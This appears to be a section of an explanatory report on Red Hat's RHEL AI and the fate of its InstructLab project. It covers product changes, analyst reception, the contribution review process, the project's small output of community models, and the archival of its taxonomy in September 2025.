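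Support for other chips took longer than the launch announcement suggested. According to Red Hat's *Release notes*, support for AMD's MI300X across the complete process, from generating data to evaluating the tuned model, became generally available only in version 1.5. Support for Intel's Gaudi 3 came in June 2025, but only for running models.

Version 1.5 was still recognisably the product from the keynote, with InstructLab's tools and a Granite 3.1 model to train. IBM was also still investing in the idea. In May 2025, *With InstructLab and RHEL AI on Cloud, IBM makes customization the future* (Hunter, 2025) announced InstructLab as a managed service on IBM's cloud and called customisation "the new currency of enterprise value". Red Hat issued a bug fix for version 1.5 on 2 September 2025, and the InstructLab project closed its main repositories to contributions that same month.

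Version 3.0 was a different product with the same name. Red Hat's *Version 3.0 release notes* describe it as an "inference platform", meaning software for running finished models. It replaces InstructLab's training tools with an inference server and a toolkit that compresses models so they need less memory and respond faster. The notes mention neither InstructLab nor Granite, and customers could not upgrade directly from version 1.5.

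The gap persisted in later versions, and InstructLab has almost certainly gone from the product. Red Hat's *Version 3.4 release notes*, from 2026, describe the same two components, with Intel's chips still at the preview stage. Red Hat's documentation for 3.5, the current version by late November 2026, covers installing the product and getting started, whereas its documentation for 1.5 had guides to writing skills and knowledge files and generating a custom model.

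Granite's position is less clear. A 2026 security notice for version 3.4.1, reproduced in Mondoo's *RHSA-2026:33531* (2026), still describes RHEL AI as a platform for developing, testing and running "Granite family" models. That wording may be outdated, but customers can still run Granite on RHEL AI because its inference server uses vLLM, an open-source program to which IBM contributes support for each new Granite model. Granite is now one of many models customers can choose, whereas the whole product once existed to improve it.

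Red Hat has also changed how it expects companies to add their own knowledge to a model. Its wider Red Hat AI 3.5 range introduced AutoRAG, which connects a company's data sources directly to AI agents, according to Techzine's *Red Hat AI 3.5 focuses on governance and shared GPUs*. AutoRAG uses retrieval, the approach that InstructLab's training had competed with in 2024.

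## How were the announcements received, and what became of InstructLab?

Analysts who covered the Denver summit mostly accepted that models were too hard to contribute to. They were less sure that companies would want a model that anyone could help change, or that developers would follow Red Hat. InstructLab set up a careful review process for public contributions but released few models, and it closed its taxonomy 16 months after the keynote.

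### The contribution problem

In *InstructLab: What if Contributing to Models Was Easy?* (2024), Stephen O'Grady of RedMonk credited Red Hat with raising a new problem at a time when every technology conference had to be about AI. He said little about the Granite models because plenty of models already existed. InstructLab reminded him of early open source, when many developers tinkered with code and some had the ability and incentive to send back improvements. Sites like Hugging Face had brought the same spirit to AI, but Red Hat believed that contributing to a model still took too much hardware, skill and data.

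O'Grady's main worry was what would happen if InstructLab succeeded. Because anyone could contribute, someone would have to track where each contribution came from and whether the project had the right to use it. Software developers have decades of practice at this, and he cited the OpenTofu project's response to allegations of copyright infringement. But contributions to a model can be almost any kind of text, and he doubted that the industry had the licences or procedures to manage them.

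LAB's reliance on synthetic data makes the problem harder. If a contribution turned out to infringe someone's copyright, Red Hat would have to delete the file and the synthetic data generated from it, then retrain the model to remove what it had learned.

O'Grady expected individual developers to welcome the lower barrier and their employers to be more wary. He thought companies might eventually change their minds, as they had about open-source software, though that took years. He disclosed that IBM and Red Hat were RedMonk customers.

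Sinclair (2024), in *At Red Hat Summit 2024, generative AI goes open source*, raised a doubt about incentives. Many companies expected their private data to give them an advantage over competitors, whereas Red Hat was asking developers to improve models together. Sinclair, who works for TechTarget's Enterprise Strategy Group, also questioned whether developer communities could improve on what data scientists already did. He thought companies would probably use a mixture of open and proprietary models, or add their own data to an open model internally. A company that did the latter would need InstructLab's tools but not its shared model. (Sinclair's firm has business relationships with technology vendors.)

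Others were more enthusiastic. Rob Strechay, lead analyst at TheCube, told TechTarget that training data was hard to get and that organisations wanted the "easy button" InstructLab could provide. Techzine's *What is the new AI project Red Hat InstructLab?* praised IBM for using Red Hat to bring its research to a wider community, and reported that the community was meant to be central to the project's development. Futurum's *Musings on Matt Hicks' Vision for AI and Virtualization* was inclined to agree with Hicks that open source and academia were at the centre of AI innovation. However, the "easy button" Strechay described would be just as useful to a company that tuned a private model and never contributed anything.

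### Doubts about the product, developers and data

Torsten Volk of Enterprise Management Associates told TechTarget, "The models don't really differentiate [vendors] all that much." He thought vendors set themselves apart through the tools that let data scientists, developers and engineers build, run and share models together. According to TechTarget, analysts expected RHEL AI to stand out mainly for its packaging, which made it easy to move between a company's own servers and the cloud. Red Hat later moved away from a product centred on Granite, which supports Volk's view.

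Forrester asked whether developers would follow Red Hat. Many were used to Ubuntu, a rival version of Linux, and had criticised Red Hat for restricting access to RHEL's source code in 2023. Forrester suggested that companies' infrastructure teams might adopt Red Hat's AI tools and perhaps impose them on developers, but thought the tools could still be a "tough sell". Even if companies imposed the tools, contributing to the public InstructLab project would still be voluntary.

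Published reactions from independent developers are scarce, so it is hard to tell how much the source-code dispute hurt InstructLab. Much of the published enthusiasm came from Red Hat staff. In a post on the company's site, employees argued that a more diverse group of contributors would keep AI from becoming a monoculture, and that tracking changes publicly would make models less of a "black box". The second point is only partly right, because anyone could read the contributions but couldn't tell from them how the trained model arrives at an answer.

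Speakers at the keynote had talked about pooling information from patients and customers to train models. At a press session, Bret Ellis of Forrester raised a privacy concern, asking what would happen when criminals targeted that information and found ways to make the model disclose it. Chris Wright replied that the whole industry was still working on this. He expected the layered security Red Hat used in Linux to help, including SELinux, which limits what each program can access, but said the tools were "less well understood" for AI.

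Wright's answer covers only part of the problem. Access controls can keep intruders out of the training files, but they do little if the model has memorised a patient's record and outputs it to an authorised user. The risk was greatest for companies training private models on sensitive data. InstructLab's shared model used contributions that were already public, though reviewers still had to keep personal information out of them.

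### How InstructLab reviewed contributions

The project had already addressed some of O'Grady's concerns. Each contribution needed an attribution file giving the material's title, source, licence and creator. In its FAQ, InstructLab (2024) recommended that any third-party material carry a licence allowing commercial use and modified versions. Contributors also had to certify that they had the right to submit the work by signing the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which the Linux kernel project uses too.

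Two teams then reviewed the submission. Triagers did the first checks, and approvers made the final decision. InstructLab's *Triaging contributions* and an overview in InstructLab's *Docs* describe the process:

1. A triager checked that the file was in the right format, had at least five examples and contained no personal information or abusive content. The triager also looked for answers that a chatbot had obviously written.
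2. The triager judged whether the examples would improve the model. Reasons for rejection included repetitive examples, answers that left out the reasoning, and skills the model already had.
3. The project generated synthetic data from the examples. If this failed, the contribution went back to its author.
4. An approver merged the contribution, and the project would use it in the next update of the model.

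Triagers could put a "legal-hold" label on a promising contribution that needed legal advice. They had to refer anything related to safety to the approvers. The project was unlikely to accept skills it considered controversial.

This was a serious attempt at governance, but it relied heavily on people reading each submission. The guide suggested automating the checks for personal data and abuse later. The project eventually added documentation for a checker called InstructLab Insights, which appears to have flagged potential violations automatically.

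Sensitive information was hard to remove once submitted because GitHub, which hosted the project, keeps earlier versions of files and comments. The guide instructed triagers to overwrite the files before closing the pull request, then delete the old versions of any comments. Even then, according to the guide, someone could find the original files with some effort.

Licensing problems of the kind that worried O'Grady could also get through. In one small case, a copy of the taxonomy that InstructLab left behind includes a synonym-listing skill whose attribution file gives a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The contributor seems to have written the skill's examples personally, so the advice on third-party material may not have applied, but a non-commercial licence was a poor fit for a project that fed a commercial product.

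The reviewers apparently also tolerated some product placement. One of IBM's own examples for mathematical reasoning is a question about how many OpenShift subscriptions a customer needs to buy for a server.

### How many contributions did the project accept?

No one appears to have published how many contributions were merged, or how many of those came from outside IBM and Red Hat. Less than two weeks after the keynote, an IBM developer wrote a script to track submissions. According to *taxonomy tracking* (Asghar, 2024), the script counted open and rejected pull requests but not merged ones.

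Several other figures give a partial picture:

- **Demand for reviews.** In October 2024, InstructLab told contributors that it couldn't say how long a review would take because it was receiving so many submissions. It gave no number.
- **Forks and stars.** A fork is a personal copy of a project, and a star is a kind of bookmark. In early 2025, the taxonomy had about 1,100 forks but only 230 stars, according to InstructLab. People usually fork a project before they propose a change, so many may have at least started a contribution. But a company could also fork the taxonomy to train a private model, and the figure doesn't show how many people submitted anything.
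- **Work on the software.** Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / instructlab / instructlab issue stats* counts 1,650 pull requests for InstructLab's main software tool, 1,002 of them merged, from 150 accounts. Automated accounts made 220 of the requests, and ten people made about 62% of the rest. These were mostly changes to code, tests and documentation, so they say little about whether people without technical training contributed to the model. Nor do the figures identify anyone's employer.

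The most direct evidence is the surviving taxonomy, which has only 16 entries in a copy stored in December 2025. Two are knowledge entries based on Wikipedia, one about Taylor Swift's fans and one about the black-capped chickadee. Three are compositional skills, which cover listing synonyms, simplifying complex text, and inclusive language. The other 11 are foundational skills, which the public could not contribute. IBM wrote at least seven of those.

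Five is better read as the minimum number of contributions InstructLab accepted. A diagram in the same copy shows an entry on the constellation Phoenix that is missing from the folders, so the maintainers may have removed or moved some entries after merging them. Some of the five may have come from IBM or Red Hat staff. Still, the range of subjects is far narrower than the launch article had invited.

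The project's restrictions kept some people from contributing. IBM's tutorial *Train open source LLMs with collected knowledge with InstructLab* showed readers how to teach a model about the film *Oppenheimer*. According to the tutorial, InstructLab was not accepting that kind of knowledge into the shared taxonomy, so readers could use it only on their own computers.

### The community models

The shared model was supposed to be the reward for all this work. InstructLab had planned to retrain it weekly, which would have produced about 70 new versions between the keynote and the closing of the taxonomy.

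Hugging Face lists four InstructLab models, not counting compressed copies. Merlinite-7b-lab and Granite-7b-lab date from around the launch, merlinite-7b-pt followed in about June 2024, and granite-3.0-8b-lab-community was online by 27 December 2024. There is no sign of anything close to weekly releases, though the list may be incomplete and the project could have updated a model without renaming it.

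Only the last of the four, *granite-3.0-8b-lab-community*, had "community" in its name. InstructLab's page for it lists a training dataset called InstructLabCommunity, which suggests that the training data included public contributions. IBM released the underlying Granite 3.0 model in October 2024, so this version came out at least five months after Hicks promised updates within days.

Few people seem to have used the community model. InstructLab's *Model Card for Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community* showed 178 downloads in a month in early 2025. A later listing on Hugging Face shows 42 downloads for the original, 541 for a compressed copy made by another user, and about 1,550 for the older Granite-7b-lab. Download counts don't include files shared in other ways, but these numbers are low for a model meant to be the common base for everyone's contributions.

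### What happened in September 2025

On 2 September 2025, InstructLab announced that its components would move to separate projects, "primarily as a framework SDK for model tuning". An SDK, or software development kit, is a set of tools and code that programmers use to build software. On 9 September, the owners archived the taxonomy repository, so people could still read and copy it but could no longer submit contributions.

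The announcement directed users to two successor projects, SDG Hub for generating synthetic data and Training Hub for fine-tuning models. These cover the parts of InstructLab that a company needs to customise a model for itself. Neither has an equivalent of the public taxonomy or the regularly updated shared model. But InstructLab's GitHub page kept its old mission statement, "to let anyone shape generative AI".

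The stated purpose, a kit for tuning models, explains the software's direction. IBM and Red Hat may have given up on the shared model because of low participation, the cost of reviewing and retraining, or a change in Red Hat's priorities, but the evidence doesn't show which of these mattered.

At its May 2025 summit, Red Hat concentrated on running finished models, according to *AI Inferencing Takes Center Stage at Red Hat Summit 2025* (2025) by the market research firm TBR. TBR described model alignment, including fine-tuning, as the company's big focus of the previous year, but cautioned that the new emphasis did not necessarily mean Red Hat cared less about alignment. The successor projects support that caution, since Red Hat's customers could still tune models after the shared model was gone.

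By 2026, Red Hat was promoting its AI products as a way to manage infrastructure, models and AI agents together. Forrester's *Red Hat Summit 2026* (2026) found this vision compelling and increasingly backed by products, but advised buyers not to take it at face value.

Hicks does not appear to have publicly explained why the shared model ended. His August 2026 remarks on trust and disclosure were about software security.
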